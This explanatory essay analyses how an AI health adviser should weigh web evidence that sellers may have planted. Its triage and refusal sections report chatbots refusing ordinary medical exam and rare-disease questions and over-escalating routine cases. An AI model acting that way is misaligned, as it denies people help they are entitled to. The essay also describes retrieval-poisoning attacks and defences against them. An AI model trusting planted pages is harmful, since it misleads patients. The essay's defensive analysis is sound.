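An opponent can exploit the expected-utility adviser by manipulating its estimate of m or by inventing stakes like the liver damage. A seller who behaves well until the estimate falls to 1% can then make the adviser switch its recommendation immediately by planting three pages. The table compares the three attacks. In each, the adviser initially recommends seeing the specialist.

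| Rule | What the opponent does | New advice | Expected loss to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Lowers the estimate of m from 5.5% to 1% | Switch now | 11.3 if m is really 10% |
| Maxmin | Raises the highest plausible m from 5% to 10% | Stay | 2.8 if m is really 1% |
| Minimax regret | Adds an offer that expires | Switch now | 11.3 if m is really 10% |

The maxmin adviser's mistake is the least harmful here because a wrong switch harms this patient four times as much as a right one helps. If the current treatment were failing, an opponent who could keep the patient on it might do more harm than one who could get the patient to switch to a useless alternative.

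### A patient who asks only once

The betting arguments assume that one person faces a series of choices and adds up the results. A patient who asks one question about one treatment cannot miss a certain gain in the way Elga describes. If an assistant advises one user against bet A and another against bet B, the two users together miss a certain gain of $5. But each has avoided a bet that could have cost $10, and might not have preferred different advice.

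The developer has more reason than either user to care about the total, because the assistant will answer similar questions many times. Over thousands of patients, good and bad luck with the treatment will roughly average out, but a mistake about m won't, because it affects every answer. Repetition strengthens the case for judging a policy by its average result, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty that made the adviser cautious.

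Manufactured doubt and the expiring offer can each change the assistant's answer to a single question, so neither requires the patient to make a series of choices. The seller can also ask the assistant the same question hundreds of times, changing a page or an offer each time, and keep whatever works to use on the next real patient.

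## What does too much caution cost, and who should set its level?

Of the three attacks compared above, the one that made the adviser too cautious did the least damage: the patient lost 2.8 points instead of 11.3. These figures come from one patient whose current treatment works, so they aren't enough to justify making an assistant err towards caution everywhere. To set a general level of caution, a developer needs to know how much harm each kind of mistake does and how often assistants make it.

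### Pricing the two mistakes

Suppose that no specialist is available, so the patient can only switch or stay, and that m is either 1% or 10%. After three favourable pages, switching is worth +3.9 at the lower rate and −11.7 at the higher one. Wrongly staying therefore costs 3.9, and wrongly switching costs 11.7. If q is the probability that the lower rate is the true one, switching is better when

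3.9 × q > 11.7 × (1 − q),

which requires q to be above 75%.

The adviser needs to be that sure after seeing the pages. Three unanimous pages are 1.7 times as likely at the higher rate, so the adviser must have been about 83% sure of the lower rate before reading them.

With the specialist back on the list, the adviser can be much less sure.

| Probability of the lower rate, after the pages | Best advice without a specialist | Best advice with a specialist |
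|---|---|---|
| Below 11% | Stay | Stay |
| 11% to 75% | Stay | See the specialist |
| 75% to 91% | Switch | See the specialist |
| Above 91% | Switch | Switch |

Telling the patient to stay is now right only if the adviser is at least 89% sure of the higher rate. At most other levels of confidence, a visit is the best recommendation, which is why "ask your doctor" is a tempting default.

At an average m of 5.5%, the treatment has a 68% chance of working and the visit is worth +0.8. But if assistants send so many people to specialists that longer waits raise the penalty for a visit from 6 to 7, the visit's value falls to −0.2 and the patient should stay. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, a review of emergency care, describes this effect in hospitals, where sending people to more urgent care than they need worsens crowding and harms other patients, which the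 patient's table doesn't account for.

It also leaves out honest sellers. Of 1,000 new treatments with honest reviews, 200 work. About 102 of those get three favourable pages, and so do 6 of the useless ones. An assistant that always says "stay" keeps patients away from the 6 useless treatments but also from the 102 that work. If most assistants do this, the makers of those 102 find few patients, and their treatments never build up the record that would have settled the doubt. One model in the SearchGEO tests already dismissed genuine software in this way when no content had been planted.

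### Missed emergencies and false alarms

The best measurements of missed dangers and false alarms come from studies of triage, deciding how soon someone needs care. These studies test caution about symptoms rather than sources, but an assistant judging a source can make the same two mistakes. Many people use AI to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. In a survey by the health research organisation KFF, cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 41% of people who use AI for health information said this was a major reason.

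OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its consumer health service, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on 60 short cases written by clinicians. They ran each case in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms. Three doctors assigned each case one of four urgency levels, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

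In cases with one clear answer, ChatGPT Health underrated 51.6% of emergencies and overrated 64.8% of nonurgent cases. Underrating was much worse, because the system told patients with signs of failing breathing to see a doctor within a day or two. Overrating led to unneeded appointments, but never to an emergency department visit. The emergencies in these cases covered only two conditions, asthma attacks and a complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further 128 answers about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health never underrated the emergency.

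More information removed much of the needless caution. ChatGPT Health overrated the urgency of 95.3% of the nonurgent cases when they described only symptoms and history, but 34.4% when they also included findings such as vital signs and test results.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, dispute the headline figure for emergencies. The original prompt made the model pick one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions. They gave the same cases to six other models. These models underrated 17% of the emergencies with the original prompt and 50% when answering a patient-style message in prose. But all the prose answers counted as underrating an emergency recommended same-day care, which graders had to record as "within 24–48 hours". And 60% of the prose answers made their advice to seek emergency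 care depend on something the patient still had to check or report. Such advice can be better than any of the four letters if the patient does the checking.

Chatbots seem to lean further towards caution in mental health. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave each chatbot 112 psychiatric cases. The chatbots underrated the urgency of 5.5% of emergencies, each time by one level. They overrated the urgency of 54% of routine cases and 80% of those that needed an assessment within a week. Of 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent.

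The chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to overrate the urgency of more cases overall, but part of this caution added no safety. The chatbots ranked the cases similarly by urgency and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between categories. Weilnhammer and colleagues used one set of messages to find better lines for each chatbot, then applied them to new messages about the same cases. Accuracy improved, and the chatbots still caught as many emergencies.

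Other comparisons also suggest that both errors can decrease together. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares 150 answers from each of three chatbots to questions about breathing problems. *ALLMTS* (2026) describes a triage system that applies external rules instead of relying on the model's own knowledge. It compares this system with two earlier methods on 50 scenarios, using GPT-5.2 for all three.

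| Test | System | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing problems | ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| Breathing problems | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| Breathing problems | Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 7.3% |
| 50 scenarios | Levine and colleagues' method | 10% | 20% |
| 50 scenarios | Gaber and colleagues' method | 18% | 24% |
| 50 scenarios | ALLMTS | 2% | 0% |

The differences in the last column for the breathing problems are small enough to be due to chance. Still, the chatbot that missed the least did not raise more false alarms than the others.

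### What people do with a warning

Frequent false alarms make a true one less informative. In the psychiatric test, the chatbots sent 94% of emergencies for immediate assessment, along with 48% of the cases that could have waited a day or two. If such cases are five times as common as emergencies, at most 28% of the people a chatbot sends for immediate assessment need it, and someone who has received this advice before might reasonably ignore it.

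There is little evidence on whether people follow such advice. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study by Verzantvoort and colleagues in which 60% of the people who got overly urgent advice intended to follow it. That 60% is only about six people, because just 10 of the study's 126 assessments were too urgent. Judson and colleagues found that 53% of the patients their tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have learned to discount such warnings, but others may have gone elsewhere or correctly judged that the tool was wrong.

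Warnings are also hard to learn from when they appear for the wrong reasons. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on the case of a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills. It showed a crisis-line banner in all 16 versions without test results and in none of the 16 with normal results, although blood tests have no bearing on the danger.

### Refusing more without catching more

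An assistant can also be too cautious by declining to answer. The first benchmark for this, XSTest, used 250 safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones, and a later one, OR-Bench, used 80,000. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports that on OR-Bench, models with stronger safety training also tended to refuse more harmless requests.

For current models, the rate depends heavily on the subject. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares three models with downloadable weights on 100,000 prompts from chatbot conversations. *HealMed* (2026) covers medical questions in nine languages, and *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) covers 610 conversations about mental health. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tests that model on eight sets of biomedical questions.

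| Material | Model | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot prompts | Beam | 2.3% |
| General chatbot prompts | GPT-OSS-120B | 4.3% |
| Medical questions | GPT-5.4 | 0.06% |
| Medical questions | GPT-4o | 0.44% |
| Mental health conversations | Claude Opus 5 | 1.6% |
| Mental health conversations | Claude Fable 5 | 0.5% |
| Medical licensing questions | Claude Fable 5 | 17.4% |
| Rare-disease diagnosis | Claude Fable 5 | 99.4% |

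Some of the general prompts may be harmful, so the right refusal rate for them is not zero, but the licensing questions are ordinary exam material. Fable 5 failed to answer 258 of the licensing questions correctly, mostly because it refused. The other three models tested all answered 215 of those 258 correctly. When Fable 5 answered, it matched or beat the others on every set. Among the rare disease cases, it refused nearly all those involving a child with an inherited metabolic disorder, and families facing such a disorder may have few other places to ask.

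Anthropic, which makes Fable 5, reported very low rates of needless refusal, but only for prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. A developer that measures caution only where it expects problems can miss another subject that the model has almost stopped discussing. Anthropic has since released newer versions, so these rates may be out of date.

Models that refuse more also aren't reliably better at detecting dangerous requests. Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. The prompts in each set differed only in how dangerous the target protein was. Grok 4.20 was best at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, but it ranked seventh for refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse at this than its predecessors and didn't catch more of the dangerous requests. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant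 Control* (2026) reports no significant correlation across 72 models between how often a model carried out harmful instructions and how often it refused harmless ones.

Refusal also has little to do with doubting evidence. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tested models on medical questions paired with counterfactual evidence. A check of 1,600 answers found no refusals, and the false evidence often misled the models. So the same assistant may refuse a harmless exam question and rely on a planted page. Making it more cautious in general would add refusals without making it less likely to rely on the page.

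It is hard to say how often a refusal drives someone to a worse source. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which draws on the views of users and mental health professionals, warns that refusals can add to a person's distress and make care harder to reach. If the assistant declines to discuss the new treatment, the patient still has the seller's three web pages, which are a worse source.

### Whose attitude to risk counts?

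The figures so far for what is lost through caution give equal weight to a point lost and a point gained. Many people don't weigh them equally. A risk-averse person will accept a lower average result to avoid the chance of a bad one, even when all the probabilities are known.

Suppose this patient weighs losses k times as heavily as gains. At m = 5.5%, the specialist scores 4 × 0.68 − k × 6 × 0.32, which is positive only if k is below about 1.4. Given the same web pages and manipulation rate, a patient who weighs losses 1.5 times as heavily as gains should therefore stay, while one who weighs them equally should make the appointment.

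*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) gives an example in which either choice seems reasonable. One treatment is certain to shorten a patient's life by two years, and another has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years. The second has a smaller average loss, 1.8 years, but many people would rather avoid the risk. There are three main views on how someone else should choose for the patient. On the permissive view, the chooser may apply any reasonable attitude to risk, including their own. On the required view, one particular attitude is correct, regardless of the patient's own. On the deferential view, the chooser should follow the patient's attitude if they know it.

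The case for deferring to a patient's caution depends partly on why the patient is cautious. If patients dislike gambles in themselves, an adviser who gambles on their behalf takes away something they value, even when the gamble succeeds. But if caution is only their strategy for living longer, another reasonable strategy serves the same goal. The case for deference must then rest on respect for the patient's autonomy, and some patients might welcome a bolder adviser.

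An assistant often doesn't know the patient's attitude to risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak holds that one should then assume the most cautious attitude within reason. In her example, a driver discovers that the back seatbelts don't work. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but not to fix the belts and arrive late. Luc Bovens goes further and thinks it can be reasonable to choose more cautiously for other people than they would for themselves.

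*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, questions this asymmetry, in which exposing someone to a loss counts as a harm but depriving them of a gain does not. A client whose financial adviser avoided every risky investment has also lost something, and treating that loss as less important is already risk-averse. The objection seems right for the patient too, since "stay" would be a risky default if the current treatment were gradually failing.

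### A representative or a tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to design an AI agent that makes risky decisions for people. A proxy agent represents its user, so it should copy the user's attitude to risk as closely as it can. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to get good results, so its developer sets its attitude to risk, or offers a few versions and publishes how each has performed.

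They model the tool on a menu of retirement portfolios. In one broker's illustration, $10,000 invested conservatively from 1970 to 2014 would have grown to about $390,000, with a maximum loss of 14%. An aggressive portfolio would have grown to about $892,000, with a maximum loss of 44%. A customer can compare these figures and choose, but only among portfolios that experts consider reasonable.

A similar menu for medical advice would have a flaw. The broker could use 44 years of market returns, but nobody has a comparable record of how often sellers plant pages. A patient who picked the "bold" version of an assistant would be choosing both how much loss to risk and how far to trust strangers on the web, and only the first is a matter of taste. The patient is the best judge of how bad it would be to lose a treatment that works, but the provider is better placed to estimate the manipulation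 rate, m, because it sees far more pages and questions than any one patient. It makes sense to take the attitude to loss from the patient and m from the provider.

The patient's attitude to risk is hard to measure. Economists often offer people hypothetical lotteries, but Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that the answers depend too much on the amounts, the probabilities and the setting. Asking people to describe in general how willing they are to take risks is cruder but more reliable. An assistant might therefore learn more by asking the patient how they would feel about losing their current treatment than by offering imaginary bets.

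Deference also has limits. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that developers could rule out reckless attitudes, much as the maker of a self-driving car wouldn't let its owner set it to drive at any speed. A patient so averse to loss that they would refuse any new treatment may also need to hear what they are likely to lose by refusing.

### Acting for one user or for all of them

A provider can object that it is choosing a policy for answering millions of people, not advising one patient. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. An artificial agent might act for the person who would otherwise have made the decision, such as the user, or for someone who controls many such decisions at once, such as a designer or regulator.

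The choice matters because caution that seems reasonable in a single case can seem excessive across many. In one of Thoma's cases, an automated rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma finds that neither irrational nor immoral. Now suppose a designer has to settle a hundred such choices at once, all in the same way. Always choosing the certain rescue would save 100 people, while always choosing the risky one would save 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. To the designer, always choosing the certain rescue seems unreasonably cautious.

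Thoma thinks a developer has to choose between the perspective of individual users and that of the whole population, because the two can lead to different designs. She sees drawbacks in both. Acting for individual users respects reasonable disagreement about risk, but may produce a worse total outcome. Acting for the whole population improves the total outcome by imposing gambles that some users would have refused. It also puts companies or governments in charge of decisions that people used to make separately.

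Thoma's examples are machines that act. An assistant that only gives advice leaves the decision to the user, which weakens the case for imposing the provider's attitude to risk. It can tell a patient which option does best on average and let them decline the gamble. But users often follow recommendations without examining them, so the default still matters. A provider might use Thoma's arithmetic to argue for a bolder default.

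### Do a million risks average out?

The provider would argue that good and bad luck cancel out over millions of patients, so the assistant should recommend whatever is best on average. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate the principle with a coin toss that wins $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails. (The average gain is $125 a bet, not the $250 they give.) Many people would refuse one such bet but accept a hundred. Over a hundred separate tosses, the chance of losing money is about 7%.

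If one toss settled all hundred bets, however, the chance of losing would be 50% and the loss would be $75,000. More bets would only make the loss larger. Thoma states that her repeated cases are independent. Cases involving planted evidence often aren't, because everyone who asks about a treatment may read the same pages, and a trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others.

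Suppose a million patients each ask about a different treatment, the assistant recommends switching whenever it finds three favourable pages, and m is 1%. In the first version, each treatment has its own seller, who has a 1% chance of planting pages, independently of the other sellers. In the second, there is a 1% chance that a single campaign plants pages about all million treatments.

| | Separate sellers | One campaign |
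|---|---|---|
| Average total | +460,000 | +460,000 |
| Usual total | about +460,000 | about +768,000 |
| Chance of an overall loss | practically none | 1% |
| Total if the campaign happens | – | −30 million |

Without a campaign, about 109,000 patients find three honest favourable pages and switch, gaining an average of 7.1 each. If there is a campaign, all one million switch and lose an average of 30 each. Adding more patients evens out the luck of individual treatments in both versions, but the chance of a campaign stays at 1%, and one campaign would cancel the gains from 39 ordinary rounds.

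A campaign that reaches every question is an extreme case. Suppose one reaches a tenth of the questions and has a 10% chance of happening, so m is still 1% for each patient. The average total is still +460,000, but there is a 10% chance of losing about 2.3 million. A smaller shared attack makes the loss smaller but, at the same m, more frequent, and the loss disappears only when the attacks are nearly independent.

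The average is the same in every version, so a provider that cares only about averages would give the same advice in all of them. Correlation removes the provider's reason for ignoring risk aversion, which was that the total was almost certain to be better, but it doesn't prove that the assistant should be more cautious. The provider is now making one large gamble with its users' health, much like the patient who faces a single choice.

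A large provider has some reason to be more cautious than the average suggests, because harm can grow faster than the number of people harmed. A health system can help a few patients who gave up a working treatment, but would struggle if hundreds of thousands needed help in the same month. But whether a well-tested drug suits one person is mostly independent of whether it suits the next. For that kind of risk, the provider's argument holds, and it has little reason to be more cautious than its users want.

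Too much caution can also harm many patients at once. If the assistant wrongly decides that a good treatment is a scam, it tells every patient who asks about it to stay on their current treatment. The maker of the good treatment can't turn to a less suspicious adviser, as it could with human doctors. And if the assistant responds to a suspected campaign by sending every patient to a specialist, they all join the queue at once, and the visit may no longer be worthwhile.

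## How can checking sources reduce the need for caution?

The rules lead to different choices for the patient largely because seeing the specialist subtracts 6 points. The table compares the options at manipulation rates (m) of 1% and 10%, and adds a specialist visit that subtracts only 1 point.

| Option | Expected utility at m = 1% (posterior 88%) | Expected utility at m = 10% (posterior 57%) |
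|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 |
| Switch now | +3.9 | −11.7 |
| Specialist at a cost of 6 | +2.8 | −0.3 |
| Specialist at a cost of 1 | +7.8 | +4.7 |

The cheap visit beats both alternatives at every posterior between 10% and 97.5%. This includes the range from 57% to 88%, so it is the best choice under expected utility, maxmin and minimax regret. Every possible value of m gives a posterior between 20% and 94%, where the visit is also best, so the adviser would no longer need to estimate m.

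### What is a check worth?

A perfect check lets the patient switch if the treatment works and stay if it doesn't, which is worth 10p before paying for the check. The check's value is 10p minus the value of the best option without it. At m = 10%, that option is to stay, so the check is worth about 5.7. At m = 1%, it is to switch for +3.9, so the check is worth 8.8 − 3.9, or about 4.9. The specialist's price of 6 is higher than both figures, but a check is worth 6.8 at m = 5.5%, so the advice changes from switching to checking to staying as m rises. Any perfect check that costs less than 4.9 would be the best option for every m from 1% to 10%.

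Most checks are imperfect, or test something other than what the patient needs to know. The next table shows the value of these checks to a patient whose only other options are to stay or switch.

| Check | Worth at m = 1% | Worth at m = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Find out for certain whether the treatment works | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Get a test result that is right 90% of the time | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Find out for certain who wrote the three pages | 2.5 | 3.5 |
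| Read one more review that is certainly honest | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Read one more page from the same search | 0 | 0 |

The last row assumes, as before, that a seller who plants any of the pages plants them all. A fourth favourable page doesn't change the advice, and a critical one brings the posterior to exactly 80%, where switching and staying are equally good. Reading more of the same search results therefore doesn't help this patient, though it takes almost no effort.

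Finding out who wrote the pages is worth at least half as much as settling the medical question, and a provider can do it once for everyone who asks about the treatment. If 1,000 patients ask, finding out who wrote them is worth at least 2,500 points in total, which is enough to justify an investigation too large to be worthwhile for any one patient.

### Asking each source separately

An assistant can't always trace the authors while the patient waits, but it can limit the damage from a few planted pages. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed an early defence of this kind, RobustRAG. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from documents that a search has found. An ordinary system puts all the documents into one prompt, where a single planted page can change how the model reads the rest.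 For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG instead works in three steps:

1. The model answers the question from each page separately.
2. The system drops any page that has no relevant information.
3. Each remaining page gets one vote, and the answer with the most votes wins.

When answers are free text, the system counts each keyword at most once per page. The model then writes an answer using the common keywords but not the pages themselves.

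Suppose a seller may have replaced k of the pages. Each replacement can take one vote from the leading answer and give it to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 2, so the result is safe if the lead exceeds 2k. Ten sources split 8 to 2 have a lead of 6. The winner survives two replacements, which leave at worst a 6 to 4 split, but three could produce a tie. Xiang and colleagues count only the pages that planted ones could not push out of the search results, and require the lead among those pages to exceed the number of planted pages.

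This guarantee means the planted pages did not change the winner, but the honest pages could still be wrong. Winning the vote may also not be enough to justify acting on the result. If all ten reviews of the patient's treatment are honest and independent, an 8 to 2 split gives a posterior of 99.9%. If the seller replaced two critical reviews with favorable ones, the honest split was 6 to 4, and the posterior is 80%. The treatment still wins, but the patient should see the specialist instead of switching. An immediate switch is safe only if the lead is at least 2k + 3.

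Later systems choose a group of pages instead of counting votes. In *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), the model again answers from each page separately, and a second model looks for contradictions between the answers. The system keeps the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict each other, and breaks ties in favor of higher-ranked pages. Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of keeping a planted page shrinks rapidly as the number of pages grows, if at most a fifth of the pages are planted and the second model rarely errs.

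Researchers disagree about whether to use search rankings when checking sources. Shen and colleagues argue that high positions are hard to fake because search engines have built up defenses against manipulation over two decades. Xiang and colleagues ignore rank because attackers can influence it. Ignoring rank seems wiser for a heavily promoted treatment, since promotion is partly an effort to rank highly.

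In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a system that forms every possible group of a fixed size from the retrieved texts and represents each group as a point in space. It looks for the smallest ball that contains more than half of the points and uses the group at its centre. This works if most groups contain no planted text. Eight texts form 56 groups of three. One planted text leaves 35 of them clean, but two leave only 20, so the condition holds only if no more than one of the eight texts is planted.

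Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, compare how each page changes the internal state of a separate language model and discard pages whose effect differs from the majority's. Their guarantee requires that fewer than half the pages are planted and that planted pages have a visibly different effect from honest ones. They argue that asserting a false claim leaves a trace that an attacker can't remove by rewording. A seller who shows only true, favourable reviews makes no false claim, so those reviews may leave no such trace.

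### What these defences cost on clean data

A defence that discards evidence can make answers worse when none of the evidence was planted. The table shows accuracy in percent, except for biographies, which a language model graded out of 100. TrustRAG is an older filter that *CamoDocs* (2026) examined.

| Defence | Model and task | Clean, plain retrieval | Clean, with defence | Attacked, plain retrieval | Attacked, with defence |
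|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | Mistral-7B, news questions | 69 | 71 | 16 | 72 |
| RobustRAG | Mistral-7B, biographies | 78 | 65 | 56 | 62 |
| ReliabilityRAG | GPT-4o-mini, news questions | 77 | 76 | 49 | 70 |
| ReliabilityRAG | GPT-4o-mini, biographies | 81 | 80 | 66 | 78 |
| PRA-RAG | Mistral-7B, general questions | 61 | 60 | 26 | 62 |
| PRA-RAG | Vicuna-7B, general questions | 67 | 53 | 31 | 49 |
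| TrustRAG | Llama-3.1-8B, invented news | 29 | 6 | – | – |

These models are small or old. The ReliabilityRAG rows use hidden instructions in the top-ranked page, which newer assistants already resist well, while the RobustRAG and PRA-RAG rows use false claims. The drop in performance on clean data is more informative. It is often small for short factual answers, but larger for long answers if the system reduces each page to keywords. ReliabilityRAG avoids most of that drop because the model still reads whole pages.

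TrustRAG's filter removed 91% of the documents even though none were planted, which is the most worrying result for the patient. The test used invented news, so the model couldn't fall back on what it already knew. With general questions, Tan and colleagues found that the same filter raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 61% to 65% when no documents were planted. A provider that tests a filter on familiar questions could therefore miss how much the filter harms answers about a treatment that came out last month.

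The formal guarantees also cover fewer questions than RobustRAG answers correctly. On the news questions, it answered 71% correctly with no planted pages, but Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for only 38% with one planted page, and for none with five of the ten pages planted.

### Counting authors instead of pages

Like Huber's test, these defences fail if a seller writes enough of the pages, so the vote should count independent sources. If the eight favourable pages come from three authors and the two critical ones from two, the vote is 3 to 2, and one dishonest author would be enough to reverse it.

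Asking more AI agents to read the pages doesn't solve this. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves that if agents share the same representation of the evidence, no one can tell from their answers whether their consensus is correct. The information missing from that representation sets a minimum error that adding agents cannot reduce.

Similar wording suggests that reports share a source, but a seller can easily reword them. Metales and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of false claims when three outlets carried identical reports, and all of them when the wording differed.

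Shared mistakes are a better sign of copying than shared correct answers. Suppose two reviewers are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. They make the same mistake on 4% of questions if they work independently, and on 20% if one copies the other. Copying therefore makes a shared mistake 5 times as likely, but a shared correct answer only 1.25 times as likely. To check for shared mistakes, an assistant needs past questions whose answers are now known.

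Another approach is to test whether opinions depend on one another. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method for groups of agents in which one early, confident message may have persuaded the rest. The method discounts votes that change under an experimental intervention and estimates how many independent votes the consensus represents. An assistant can't run this kind of experiment on web sources, but it can keep records of its own work. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* suggests recording which pieces of evidence support a conclusion and which connections an agent added itself.

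A simpler step is to check separately whether papers share an origin, because Krishna and colleagues found that a model can recognise a shared trial and still ignore it when weighing the evidence. A program could ask which papers share a trial, merge those papers, and only then ask the model to weigh what remains.

Merging reports from the same source should not always mean counting them as one. Shao and colleagues calculated that three agreeing reports from one source, each right 65% of the time, are worth 1.7 independent reports if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, and about 1.3 if it is 0.6. If an assistant must count each source once, it should use what most of the source's reports say instead of the earliest report. When the errors were independent, this choice cut the average squared error in the posterior by more than half.

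Strong models can do this arithmetic once they know how the reports depend on each other. When the prompt stated the dependence and grouped reports by source, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the correct posterior in at least 2,970 of 2,976 cases. On the web, finding out how the reports depend on each other is the hard part.

### Learning trust from past errors

An assistant that answers many questions can compare a source's claims with what later turned out to be true. *Optimization with Multi-sourced Information and Unknown Reliability* (Guo, Jiang and Shen, 2025) builds such comparisons into distributionally robust optimization. This method picks the decision with the best worst-case average over all probability distributions close to an estimate. In the paper, the estimate mixes the predictions of several sources, each weighted by trust. It also corrects for past errors,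 so if a source has always predicted 1 too high, the model subtracts 1 from its next prediction.

One paper compares three ways to update trust. In one example, the first source starts with trust of 60% and its latest prediction is off by 2, while the second starts with trust of 40% and its latest prediction is off by 1.

- The min-max rule moves a fixed amount of trust from the least accurate source to the most accurate one. With a step of one percentage point, trust becomes 59% and 41%.
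- The exponential rule multiplies each source's trust by e^(−η × error) and rescales the results to add up to 100%. With η = 0.5, trust becomes about 48% and 52%.
- The variable-share rule does the same, then redistributes some of the trust so that a source that has lost nearly all of it can recover if it improves.

Guo and colleagues tested the rules on simulated decisions about allocating resources to four regions, using three sources with different strengths. After 200 rounds, the average loss was $7,300 to $8,300 with learned trust and $13,300 to $15,800 for a model that relied on a single source. They also proved that under the exponential rule, trust in a source that is consistently more accurate on average approaches 100%.

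That result assumes that sources are independent and that each one's accuracy stays the same, but a seller can be honest until cheating becomes profitable. Suppose a site has earned 99.9% of the trust under the exponential rule with η = 0.5. If its predictions are then off by 2 each time while the only other source is exactly right, the site still holds most of the trust after six bad predictions. The variable-share rule adapts faster, but it also lets a dishonest site regain trust. An assistant should therefore limit the influence of even a trusted source, as the trust region does.

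An assistant giving medical advice also rarely finds out whether a patient's treatment worked, whereas Guo and colleagues' model receives the true demand after every round.

### A one-sentence warning

A much easier measure is to warn the model. In a study published in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025, Mount Sinai researchers gave chatbots fictional patient cases containing made-up medical terms. The chatbots often accepted the terms and described the nonexistent conditions or treatments in detail. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbots spread medical misinformation, Mount Sinai finds*, errors fell significantly when the prompt began with one sentence saying that the information might be inaccurate.

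The warning is worth including because it takes almost no effort to add, but it provides no new evidence about the particular case. It probably works best with an invented term, which the model can recognize as unfamiliar once it has a reason to look. The patient's treatment is real, though, and the model may know nothing that contradicts the three pages. In that case, a general warning acts like a higher estimate of m and makes the assistant doubt honest reviews as well. The cautionary prompts in HAE-GEO also led agents to check more often, which may be the more useful effect.

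### Which question to ask next

When an assistant can make only a few checks, it should choose those most likely to affect the decision. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (Harikumar, Katt et al., 2026) studies this problem for a doctor who has to choose a treatment for a new patient and can look up the outcomes of a few earlier patients. Some of the new patient's measurements, such as a cholesterol reading, may be off by up to a margin ε.

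Their method scores each treatment by its worst predicted outcome for any reading within the margin, and the best choice is the one with the highest score. It then looks up the earlier case it expects to most reduce uncertainty about that choice. If the margin ε is 0, this becomes the ordinary method of looking for whatever would best identify the treatment with the highest predicted outcome.

Harikumar and colleagues simulated three treatments, one with outcomes that changed smoothly with the measurement and two with outcomes that rose and fell sharply. They tested each method's choices on 5,000 altered readings. Their method had better average and worst-case outcomes than five alternatives, and it changed its recommendations less often as data came in. The ordinary method was more accurate when the readings were unaltered.

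The margin, ε, also has to match the size of the alterations. A small margin worked best when the alterations were small, and medium margins worked better when they were larger. On real data about when to schedule follow-up visits for osteoarthritis, the robust method did well with a margin of 0.7 but poorly with a margin of 20, because the larger margin covered changes too extreme to be useful.

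In this work, an expert says which measurements may be wrong, and the earlier patients' records are honest. An assistant searching the web has neither advantage, since a seller may have written the next page it opens. It can still apply the same principle and ask what would change a robust decision. In the patient's case, that means finding out who wrote the pages it already has before collecting more.

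### How to word the advice

After these checks, the assistant may still have a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. Its answer should give a recommendation, the range behind it, what would change it and the cheapest useful check. For the patient, it could read:

> I recommend seeing a specialist before you switch. Three reviews praise this treatment, but it isn't clear who wrote them. Its chance of working for you is probably between 57% and 88%, depending on how likely it is that the seller wrote them. Switching now would be reasonable if three unconnected reviewers wrote them, but I'd recommend staying on your current treatment if the seller did. My advice assumes that losing a treatment that works would be much worse for you than missing a better one. Before you book an appointment, you could ask your pharmacist whether a regulator has assessed the new treatment.

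The recommendation comes first because the patient asked for one. A single figure of 68% would look like a measured success rate and hide the main reason for doubt. The assistant has to guess what matters to the patient, since it can't find that on a web page, and the sentence about losing a working treatment lets the patient correct the guess.

Explaining what would change the advice also helps the seller, who can read the same answer and invent three unconnected reviewers. So the AI should suggest checking with someone the seller can't easily pay or impersonate, and the patient should find that person's contact details somewhere other than the three pages.
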